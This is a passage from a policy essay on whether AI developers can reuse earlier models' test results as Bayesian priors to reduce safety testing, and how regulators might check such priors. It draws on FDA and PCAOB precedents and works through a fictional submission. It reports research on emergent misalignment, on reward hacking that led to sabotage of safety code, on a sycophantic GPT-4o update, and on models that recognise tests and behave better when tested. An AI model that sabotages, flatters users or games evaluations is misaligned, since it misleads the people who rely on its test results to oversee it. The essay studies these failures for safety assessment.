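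Suppose a developer has measured the failure rates of several earlier models, which average 1 in 5,000 on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how sure the developer can be, before testing the next model, that it will fail less than once in 1,000 uses. The calculation assumes that the logarithms of the failure rates follow a normal distribution, and that the developer had no view about their average or spread before measuring the earlier models.

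| Earlier models measured | Their rates typically differ from the average by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 79% |
| 8 | 97% | 85% |

A developer whose new model has eight similar predecessors could therefore justify a strong prior, but only if it had measured their failure rates. Tests that find no failures give only an upper bound on the rate. Eight models with no failures in 3,000 tests each could have nearly the same failure rate or rates that differ a hundredfold. If a model fails in 1 of 5,000 uses, observing about 20 failures takes about 100,000 graded uses of that model. A developer could collect that many from public use, but usually not from testing before release.

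Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, make two objections to this approach. The assessor has to state a belief about every possible family of systems, which is harder than stating one about a single system. It is also hard to show that software systems are similar enough to belong to one family. AI developers face a further problem because they deliberately change the training of each new model, so it isn't a random draw from the same population as the others.

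Some methods use the data to decide how much to borrow from each earlier model. One calculates the probability that each old source has the same underlying rate as the new one, and borrows more from sources where that probability is higher. Ohigashi and colleagues recommend that analysts report how much they borrowed in total and, where possible, from each source. Readers could then see whether a prior supposedly based on eight models depends almost entirely on one.

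Researchers have hardly tested borrowing evidence between closely related AI models. Ergun and colleagues found that priors based on public test results did no better than starting at one half. But in 46 of their 79 cases, they had too little data on the particular model and used an average over all models instead, so their result is weak evidence about what a developer could learn from a model's immediate predecessor.

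### Robust mixture priors

Borrowing evidence from older systems is dangerous when the new system differs from them, which statisticians call *prior-data conflict*. A *robust mixture prior* is meant to protect against this by combining the borrowed prior with a vague one and giving each a starting weight. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets a weight of 0.2 on the vague prior as a 20 percent chance of conflict. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability that its prior gave to the new results, as *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) sets out. If the results are very unlikely under the borrowed prior, most of the weight moves to the vague one.

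This protection doesn't work when failures are rare. Suppose the developer gives equal weights to an optimistic prior, Beta(1, 2001), which is equivalent to 2,000 clean tests, and the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Under a Beta(1, b) prior, the probability that n tests are all clean is b/(b + n). For 994 tests, that is 2,001/2,995, or 67 percent, under the optimistic prior and 1/995, or 0.1 percent, under the uniform prior. After 994 clean tests, the optimistic prior therefore has 99.8 percent of the weight. The developer needs 1,003 clean tests, only nine more than the 994 it would need with the optimistic prior alone.

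The uniform part of the prior, which was meant to represent doubt about the model, mostly represents the possibility that the model fails constantly. A few clean tests rule that out. A cautious tester would worry about a failure rate like 1 in 500, which those tests do much less to rule out. The uniform prior gives rates that low almost no weight.

Statisticians know this effect as a form of Lindley's paradox. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns that a very vague component looks harmless but pushes weight towards the borrowed evidence. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed data, analysts can avoid the paradox by choosing the starting weight and the vagueness together. In the running example, the developer would have to put 99.85 percent of the starting weight on the uniform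 part for the two parts to be weighted equally after 994 clean tests.

A simpler remedy is to make the sceptical part describe a plausible bad model. The protection this gives depends almost entirely on the failure rate the developer assumes for that model. If the assumed rate is one failure in 500 uses, and the two parts again start with equal weights, the developer needs about 2,040 clean tests. If the assumed rate is just above the target, the developer needs about 4,100, which is more than with no prior at all.

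### What one failure changes

Suppose one test fails. A plan that allows one failure needs 4,742 tests, and the Bayesian calculation requires almost the same number. But the prior Beta(1, 2001) still counts as 2,000 of those tests, so the developer can release the model after about 2,740 new ones, including the failed one. The failure raises the total number of tests required but doesn't reduce the credit for the predecessor, even though it may be the first sign that the new model isn't like the old one.

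A formal check for conflict between the prior and the test results would not necessarily help. A Beta(1, 2001) prior gives a 33 percent chance of at least one failure in 994 tests, so the check would not flag a single failure. The chance falls below 5 percent only for three or more failures.

The mixture with a uniform part reacts even more slowly, as the table shows. Both mixtures start with equal weights.

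| Failures in 994 tests | Weight on the optimistic part if the other part is uniform | If the other part is a failure rate of 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 45% |
| 3 | 96% | 12% |
| 6 | 47% | 7% |

With a uniform part, the developer would still rely mainly on the old evidence until the sixth failure, when the new model was failing at six times the target rate. A developer could avoid this by committing in advance to drop all the old evidence after one failure, but it would then need the full 4,740 or so tests of the new model.

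### Claims that a new version is no worse

Developers often say only that a new model is probably no worse than the last. Littlewood and colleagues note that French railway law similarly requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the one it replaces. They use conservative Bayesian inference to work out what such a claim can support.

In one example, an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. Before testing, the chance that the new system fails on its next use could be as high as 11 percent. This upper limit falls to about 0.5 percent after 10 tests without a failure and to about 1 in 960 after 1,000. It never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many tests the new system passes, because the new system may be only as good as the old one.

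Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's posterior as the new system's prior is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The new system may only match an excellent old one, or improve on a poor one just enough to pass the tests and still fail later. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 and the new one passes 10,000 tests. Reusing the old posterior gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 12,100 for the new system, but the worst case is about 1 in 7,200.

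The new version may need more testing than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has completed the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed. Its maker was 90 percent sure that this version met its engineering goal. For the next version, the maker has only the weaker claim, held with 80 percent confidence, that it is no less safe than the first. In the worst case, the next version therefore needs 170 million miles.

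*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that a long clean record for the old version can also reduce confidence in the new one. A maker may know that systems built by its new methods are usually at least as good as those built by its old ones. But if the old system proves exceptionally good, the new one is less likely to match it. In the worst case, all the doubt about the improvement applies when the old system is exceptionally good.

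The problem disappears under a stronger condition called *unconditional improvement*, in which the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one is the same whatever the old version's failure rate. As the old version's clean record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches the value from the single-system formula, with φ replacing t, the assessor's belief in that system. Suppose the developer has some confidence that both models fail at most once in 10,000 uses and is 90 percent sure of the improvement. The developer must then still run 830 tests on the new model, even with an unlimited clean record for the old one. If the developer is only 80 percent sure, the number rises to 1,731.

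Salako and colleagues describe situations that meet the stronger condition, for example when a system gains an independent safety monitor and the new system can fail only where the old one would also have failed. The AI equivalent is an unchanged model with a new filter that can only block replies. A retrained model is more like a replacement built by supposedly better methods, which supports only the weaker claim. Even fixing a known defect can make a system worse, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The developer would have to base φ on how often its earlier fixes made things worse.

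Small risks also accumulate over a series of releases. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on robots that revise their own training, points out that a safety bound for one round doesn't guarantee safety across all rounds. If each of six releases in a year has up to a 5 percent chance of missing the safety target, the chance that at least one misses it could be as high as 30 percent.

A developer can avoid relying on evidence from earlier models by releasing the new version in stages and using its own record. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further a system can operate before the risk of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. Each safe period extends this "confidence horizon", but the process can be slow. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference. With a uniform prior instead, a developer that accepts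 a 10 percent risk of any failure could allow about 330 further uses after 2,994 clean tests, then about 370 more if those were clean. This pace might suit a few dangerous agent tasks but not a chatbot with a billion queries a day.

### Narrow training with broad effects

All these methods assume that a small change to a model usually has a small effect on its behaviour. Experiments on *emergent misalignment* show how badly this assumption can fail. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. Both sets of insecure examples contained the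 same kind of code, so a developer that compared only the code would have missed the difference in the users' requests, which changed the result.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. Training on harmless examples can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that after GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions, the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent.

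Changes this large are easy to detect. If a model misbehaves 20 percent of the time, 14 tests have a 96 percent chance of revealing it. The experiments are therefore a strong argument against releasing a retrained model without testing it, but a weaker argument against cutting the number of tests from 2,995 to 994. A rise in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 uses to 1 in 500 is the more worrying change when deciding whether to make that cut, and none of these studies measured rates that low.

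Tests of the wrong kind can miss even a large change in a model's behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks in which it learned to cheat. It then misbehaved in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12 percent of the time. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour continued in agent tasks. A developer that had tested its earlier models mainly in conversation would have had good results from those models to rely on, and similar tests of the new model would have agreed with them.

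### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its usual checks but was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. Among other changes, it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

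A larger sample of the same tests would not have found the problem, since none of them measured it. A prior based on earlier versions would have made matters worse by adding more evidence about other failures. OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch the previous May. Even if all five were good, that would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that at least 55 percent of such updates are good.

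The testers' unease was evidence about the new version itself, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It later said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence for them was qualitative. This problem was also unusually easy to correct, because users noticed the flattery and complained within days.

### How much successive versions have in common

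Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models the same 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 21 percent of them directly in March and 5 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8 percent. The change in GPT-3.5 could be chance, but the change in GPT-4 is too large for that. GPT-4 improved, so a developer that had used its March results as a prior for the June version would have run more tests than necessary. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows how much behaviour can change in three months under the same product name.

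When failures are rare, even finding out which version is better takes a lot of testing. In the password test of Reichherzer and colleagues, 2,000 attempts without a failure show only that a version's failure rate is probably below about 1 in 670. The researchers needed roughly 350,000 attempts in total to confirm that the training had helped. If two versions each get through 2,000 attempts without a failure, that is therefore little evidence that the new one is no worse, because either could still fail many times as often as the other. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that an overall improvement can hide new failures on cases that the previous version handled correctly, and recommends keeping a set of tests that every generation has to repeat.

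Some evidence also suggests continuity between models. Reichherzer and colleagues amplified the failure in six differently trained versions of the same model and measured how far each version's output probabilities had moved from the original's. At any given distance, the six versions failed at similar rates, over a range in which those rates varied by a factor of about 10,000. If this relationship held more widely, a developer could base its discount weight on a measured distance between models. So far the evidence comes from one small model, one prompt and one kind of failure.

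In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity that predicted whether a model would show the broad misbehaviour, and they could restore normal behaviour by training on a few hundred examples of good answers. A developer might therefore check whether retraining has disturbed such patterns before relying on evidence from the previous model, though this would detect only the changes that researchers already know how to recognise.

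### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do. Passing tests is then weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails once in 500 real uses on average, but recognises 90 percent of its tests and never fails those. Only about 300 of 2,995 tests then measure its ordinary behaviour. It has a 55 percent chance of passing all 2,995, compared with 0.25 percent if it recognised none of them. With 994 tests, its chance of passing them all is 82 percent.

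Borrowing evidence from the predecessor makes this error larger, because the prior then includes clean results from tests that the predecessor recognised as tests. The discount weight doesn't correct for this, because two models that both recognise tests will produce results that agree. Records from real use are better evidence if the developer can detect failures there.

### Ariane 5

A system can stay the same while its use changes. Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also applies to this case, where the developer claims the new conditions are no more demanding than the old ones. They cite the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4.

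Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after launch on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance software, which Ariane 4 had also used, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast. The number became too large, and the guidance unit shut down. A backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.

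The engineers had considered this kind of error and protected four of the seven variables at risk. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable that failed, this was true only on Ariane 4's flight path. The calculation that caused the failure served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It kept running because an earlier version of the rocket had needed it, and the engineers preferred not to change software that had worked well.

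The inquiry board found that nobody had tested the guidance system on a simulated Ariane 5 flight path, although this was technically possible. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the fault, because none of them reached the velocities that triggered it. Under the new conditions the guidance software failed every time, so one realistic simulation would have exposed the fault. An AI developer takes the same risk when it gives a chatbot with a long clean record new tools and lets it act as an agent.

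## How a regulator could check a developer's prior

Drug and device companies in the United States can already ask the FDA to let earlier evidence replace part of a new trial. The FDA has reviewed such requests for years and has published what it expects to see. Like AI developers, these companies profit from approval, know more about their products than the regulator does, and want that knowledge to reduce the testing required. The FDA's methods would still need some adjustment for AI, because a trial usually measures a common outcome in a few hundred patients, while a safety test looks for a failure that may not occur even once in thousands of uses.

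### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) covers devices. The agency's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) covers drugs and biological products such as vaccines. Both contain nonbinding recommendations.

Under the draft, a company sets out its prior in the trial protocol before the trial begins. It describes every source of evidence it used, every source it left out and why, and any evidence that counts against the product. It also justifies the discount it applied to old results and says how it will respond if the new results conflict with them. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the FDA, besides allowing Bayesian methods, requires companies to justify their priors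 and work out a design's error rates in advance.

The company must also explain why it can't run a trial without borrowed data. Most proposals have come from paediatrics and rare diseases, where patients are scarce. Many AI developers would not meet this condition, because if the tests are automated, they can usually run the missing 2,000.

To measure how much a design borrows, the 2010 guidance compares the uncertainty left after the trial with and without the earlier data:

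effective sample size = n × V1/V2.

Here n is the number of patients in the new trial, V1 is the variance of the result without borrowing, and V2 is the variance with it. Subtracting n gives the number of patients "borrowed". The FDA treats a prior as possibly too strong if it borrows more patients than the new trial enrols. It also recommends that the company's claim have a lower probability before the trial than it needs afterwards for the trial to succeed.

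The prior worth 2,000 tests meets the second recommendation because the developer starts 86.5 percent sure and must reach 95 percent. It fails the first because the developer would run only 994 new tests, fewer than the 2,000 the prior stands in for.

In the draft, the FDA explains why a discount is needed, using the example of a drug already tested in adults. If the company gave the adult results full weight, those results would often be enough to meet the standard for success, and the drug would pass regardless of what happened in the children's trial. The FDA also suggests that companies may benefit from choosing the borrowing method before they know the results they will borrow.

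Finally, the company has to show how often its design would lead to a wrong decision. Under the 2010 guidance, it simulates many trials of a product just bad enough to be refused and counts how many succeed. In the running example, the rate can be calculated directly. A model that fails exactly once in 1,000 uses has a 37 percent chance of passing 994 tests, compared with 5 percent for the full series. If the FDA finds the company's error rate too high, the company can discount the old data further, enrol more patients or accept a stricter standard for success.

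The 2026 draft describes another calculation for priors that summarise real evidence. The company simulates treatments from several plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, and reports how many of those that pass actually work. For the 994 tests, this would reproduce the earlier result that 5 to 18 percent of the models that pass miss the target, depending on the developer's calibration.

The draft also advises against measuring borrowing by the rise in the ordinary error rate, partly because many methods borrow less when new results disagree with old ones. That reason is weak for rare failures, because even a mixture prior may keep nearly all the borrowed evidence when a worse model passes its tests by chance. An AI regulator should therefore ask for both figures.

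### A treatment approved with borrowed patients

Rebyota is a treatment made from donated stool that helps prevent repeated infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. Its maker planned two large trials against a placebo. *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3* (Khanna, Assi and colleagues, 2022) reports that few patients would risk getting the placebo when doctors could already offer them stool transplants. The FDA suggested borrowing data, so the company ran one large trial and added results from a smaller, earlier one.

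| | Success with Rebyota | Success with placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial (82 patients) | 64.1% | 44.2% | 19.9 points |
| New trial (262 patients) | 71.2% | 62.4% | 8.8 points |
| Estimate for the new trial after borrowing | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 points |

After borrowing, the probability that Rebyota was better than the placebo was 99.1 percent. The company and the FDA had set two thresholds, 97.5 percent for evidence equal to one good trial and about 99.9 percent for evidence equal to two. Rebyota passed only the lower one. With uniform priors and no borrowing, the new trial would have given a probability of about 92 percent and passed neither threshold. Most of the gain came from the old placebo group, whose poor results pulled down the estimate for the new placebo group.

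The two trials had used different rules for which patients to count, so the FDA asked the company to apply the new trial's rules to the data borrowed from the earlier trial. The company had also found that its preliminary data from the earlier trial wrongly left out six patients. Neither correction changed which threshold the result met, but an AI regulator could expect similar problems whenever a developer changes its grader or its definition of a failure between models.

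According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes 176th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2022), outside advisers voted 13 to 4 that the data showed Rebyota was effective. Some doubted that the result was statistically robust, and the committee broadly agreed that the company should keep studying the treatment if the FDA approved it. The FDA approved it later that year.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors' reliance on controls

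The FDA examines a prior before the trial. The PCAOB checks auditors' judgements after the audit, by reading their files to see whether they had enough evidence when they signed their opinions. This includes the evidence for any decision to rely on a client's controls, which allows an auditor to take a smaller sample.

In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors concluded that 8 of the 64 audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. In four audits, KPMG had not sufficiently tested controls it had selected for testing. In four audits, possibly including some of the same ones, it had not identified and tested any control that addressed a particular risk. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes 6 deficient audits out of 64, including two with each of these problems.

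Poor testing of controls can undermine the rest of an audit. In earlier reports, the PCAOB repeatedly found samples that were too small because auditors had based the sample sizes on controls they had not tested properly. Inspectors seldom object to the sampling itself. They cited KPMG under the sampling standard four times in 2023, once in 2024 and not at all in 2025, while 15 of the 21 citations in 2025 came under the standard for auditing controls. An AI regulator might likewise find more errors in the evidence behind a prior than in the calculations that use it.

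The PCAOB inspected 64 KPMG audits, choosing 48 because they looked risky, 12 at random and 4 to study particular topics. All eight deficient audits came from the risky group. Finding no serious deficiency in the 12 random audits shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 22 percent of the firm's audits were deficient. Inspectors also read only part of each file.

An inspection can show that a belief was poorly supported, but it rarely shows whether the belief was wrong. PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's papers and the client's public statements but not the client's own books. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This may mean that most poorly supported opinions were correct, or that inspectors could not see the errors.

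A regulator's own standards may also shift. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds at 1 in 14,000 that chance explains the four largest firms' improvement from 2024 to 2025. The auditors may have improved, or the inspections may have grown more lenient. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the better results came from a mostly new board and inspection programme.

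### Seven checks on a developer's prior

An AI regulator could review the developer's belief before testing, like the FDA, inspect the developer's files, like the PCAOB, and then compare the belief with what happens after release.

A regulator would start with the sources of the prior. The developer would hand over every relevant test series, including those it left out of the prior, along with the prompts, the grader and the reasons for the discount weight. This would expose selective reporting, evidence counted twice and old tests that measured something different. It would not expose tests that the developer never recorded, unless developers had to register each series before running it. Rechecking a sample of old replies would reveal little about rare grading mistakes. If the regulator rechecked 300 replies and found no missed failures, it could conclude only that the grader had missed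 failures in fewer than about 1 in 100 replies, and that limit is ten times the target rate. Planting known failures among the replies would test the grader better.

Next, the regulator would calculate the equivalent prior sample. This would show how strong a belief is, even when the developer expresses it in mild words, but not whether it is true. The FDA's formula suits common outcomes, for which doubling the sample roughly halves the variance. When every test is clean, doubling the number of tests cuts the variance to about a quarter, so under the formula the 2,000-test prior would count as nearly 8,000 borrowed tests. A regulator should count equivalent clean tests directly instead.

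A regulator could recalculate the result under a sceptical prior to see how much the conclusion depends on the developer's optimism. The FDA suggests such priors for drugs when closely related drugs have failed, and an AI regulator could use one when similar models had misbehaved after release. But a sufficiently sceptical prior can make any submission fail, so the regulator would have to publish the prior in advance and give evidence for it.

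Requiring a minimum number of tests would limit the damage from a mistaken belief. If a developer's prior could count for no more tests than the developer ran, the developer would need at least 1,497 new tests for a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A model that failed at twice the target rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing, but a model just above the target would still have a 22 percent chance. No minimum would help if the tests could not detect the failure.

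A regulator could use registered forecasts to check the developer instead of the model. Before testing, the developer would give the regulator its probability that the model would meet each target. After release, the regulator would score each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the model met the target and 0 if it didn't. A developer that always said 86.5 percent would average about 0.12 if it was well calibrated and 0.24 if its models met only 70 percent of the targets. The regulator would have to choose the questions, or the developer could improve its score with easy ones. Collecting enough forecasts might also take years.

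Independent experts could provide a second prior, preferably before seeing the developer's. They might notice a change in training that the developer had dismissed as harmless. But they would probably depend on documents from the developer, and they could all make the same mistake. Experts are also often overconfident, so the regulator should first test them on questions with known answers.

The last check is to compare the claimed failure rate with failures after release. If a developer claims a rate of 1 in 100,000, the regulator should expect about 100 failures in 10 million monitored uses. If the claim is right, the count would normally fall between about 80 and 120. This is the most direct check on the developer's belief, but it comes after the public has been exposed to the risk.

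It also works only if monitoring detects the failures. If the monitor misses half of them, a model that fails twice as often as claimed will show about 100 failures and appear to confirm the claim. If the monitor also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good replies, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms in 10 million uses, and people would have to find the 100 real failures among them.

### A fictional submission

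Suppose Norvale, an invented company, wants to release an agent that manages customers' accounts. A failure is any change to an account without the customer's permission, and the target rate is 1 in 1,000. Norvale reports 4,000 clean tests of its previous agent and gives them a weight of 0.5, so the prior is worth 2,000 tests. It then runs 994 clean tests of the new agent and says it is 95 percent sure the agent meets the target.

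| Check | What the regulator finds | Clean tests of the new agent this would require |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | One of the 4,000 old tests was a failure, which Norvale blamed on the test environment without evidence | About 1,900 |
| Equivalent prior sample | Norvale borrowed twice as many tests as it ran | No fixed number, but a reason to look harder |
| Sceptical prior | Someone who gave even odds to Norvale's prior and to a failure rate of 1 in 500 would be only 79 percent sure | About 2,040 |
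| Minimum number of tests | Norvale ran too few | 1,497 |
| Registered forecasts | Of 20 earlier targets that Norvale was 86.5 percent sure of meeting, it met 14 | About 1,790, if it is right 70 percent of the time |
| Independent experts | They are 50 percent sure that the agent meets the target | 2,302 |

One old failure nearly doubles the number of new tests needed, even if that failure is given half weight, so the regulator needs the full test log rather than a summary. The forecasting record is weaker evidence, because a well-calibrated company with independent forecasts would still do this badly about 4 percent of the time.

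The regulator shouldn't add these requirements together, because they mostly address the same doubt. It could average Norvale's prior with the experts', which would require about 1,660 tests, but that would give Norvale's optimistic prior half the initial weight after several checks had cast doubt on it. If the regulator used the experts' prior alone, Norvale would need 1,308 more clean tests, and its prior evidence would save about 700 tests compared with a uniform prior.

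If the agent passed, the regulator could require Norvale to monitor 20,000 real uses and withdraw the agent after 29 failures. An agent that failed at exactly the target rate would reach 29 failures about 3 percent of the time, while one that failed at twice that rate would do so about 97 percent of the time. These figures assume the monitor catches every failure. Norvale could monitor the uses in stages, so a bad agent would reach few customers before the company withdrew it.

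### Who could carry out the checks now

The European Union's AI Office has the widest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can also restrict or withdraw a model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would let it obtain a test log, recalculate a prior and commission a second one.

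However, developers don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so the Office may see a developer's prior only after the model is in use. The Office can evaluate a model itself mainly when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Norvale's unauthorised changes to accounts would probably not count as a systemic risk.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must set a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in their risk assessments, and the Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. The AI Office could therefore ask a company how often its earlier assessments had proved right and require a wider margin if the company couldn't answer. The Code includes no method for scoring past assessments.

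California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state much less power over testing. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These duties could help outsiders compare developers' claims with later incidents, but the state doesn't approve models and the law doesn't require developers to state a prior. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

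Evaluators inside the companies can see more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

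These evaluators could check the sources of a prior well, since they may be able to find test results that a company left out of its submission. But they have no legal power to demand more tests or stop a release. The companies also decide which evaluators to admit and negotiate what those evaluators may examine.

METR's earlier work shows how evaluators can handle secret evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR told readers that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on unpublished evidence. It also published its original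 review and explained how the two versions differed. Evaluators who examined a prior could do the same, so that readers would at least know which parts they had to take on trust.

### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Checking a prior may cost more than running the tests it would replace. That could well be true for Norvale, because 700 automated tests may cost less than one meeting with the regulator. Submitting a prior is optional, so a developer that finds the process too expensive can run the full series. The checks are worth the effort when tests are expensive or when a company will use the same method for many releases.

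The regulator could also save money by inspecting only some submissions, as the PCAOB does. If it inspected a random quarter of them in full, a company that filed eight inflated priors would have only a 10 percent chance of escaping inspection every time. This would deter companies only if the penalty were large enough and inspectors could recognise an inflated prior.

Developers have fair reasons for secrecy. Test logs can contain dangerous instructions and reveal how a company trains its models, and published test prompts can become useless because later models may learn the answers. A regulator can examine the logs and prompts without publishing them. The PCAOB identifies audited companies in its findings only by letter and industry, and it keeps criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months. An AI regulator could keep the prompts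 secret but publish the equivalent prior sample, the discount weight, the number of new tests and the forecasting record. None of these would help an attacker, and other companies would learn little from them.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to challenge a leading developer. Much of the statistical work is manageable, and the FDA already asks companies for their data and code so that its staff can repeat the calculations. The AI Office can appoint outside experts. It is much harder to judge whether a retrained model resembles its predecessor closely enough to justify a weight of 0.5, and developers don't yet know how to do this reliably either. The regulator can put the burden of proof on the developer and require the full series of tests if the developer can't prove the resemblance.
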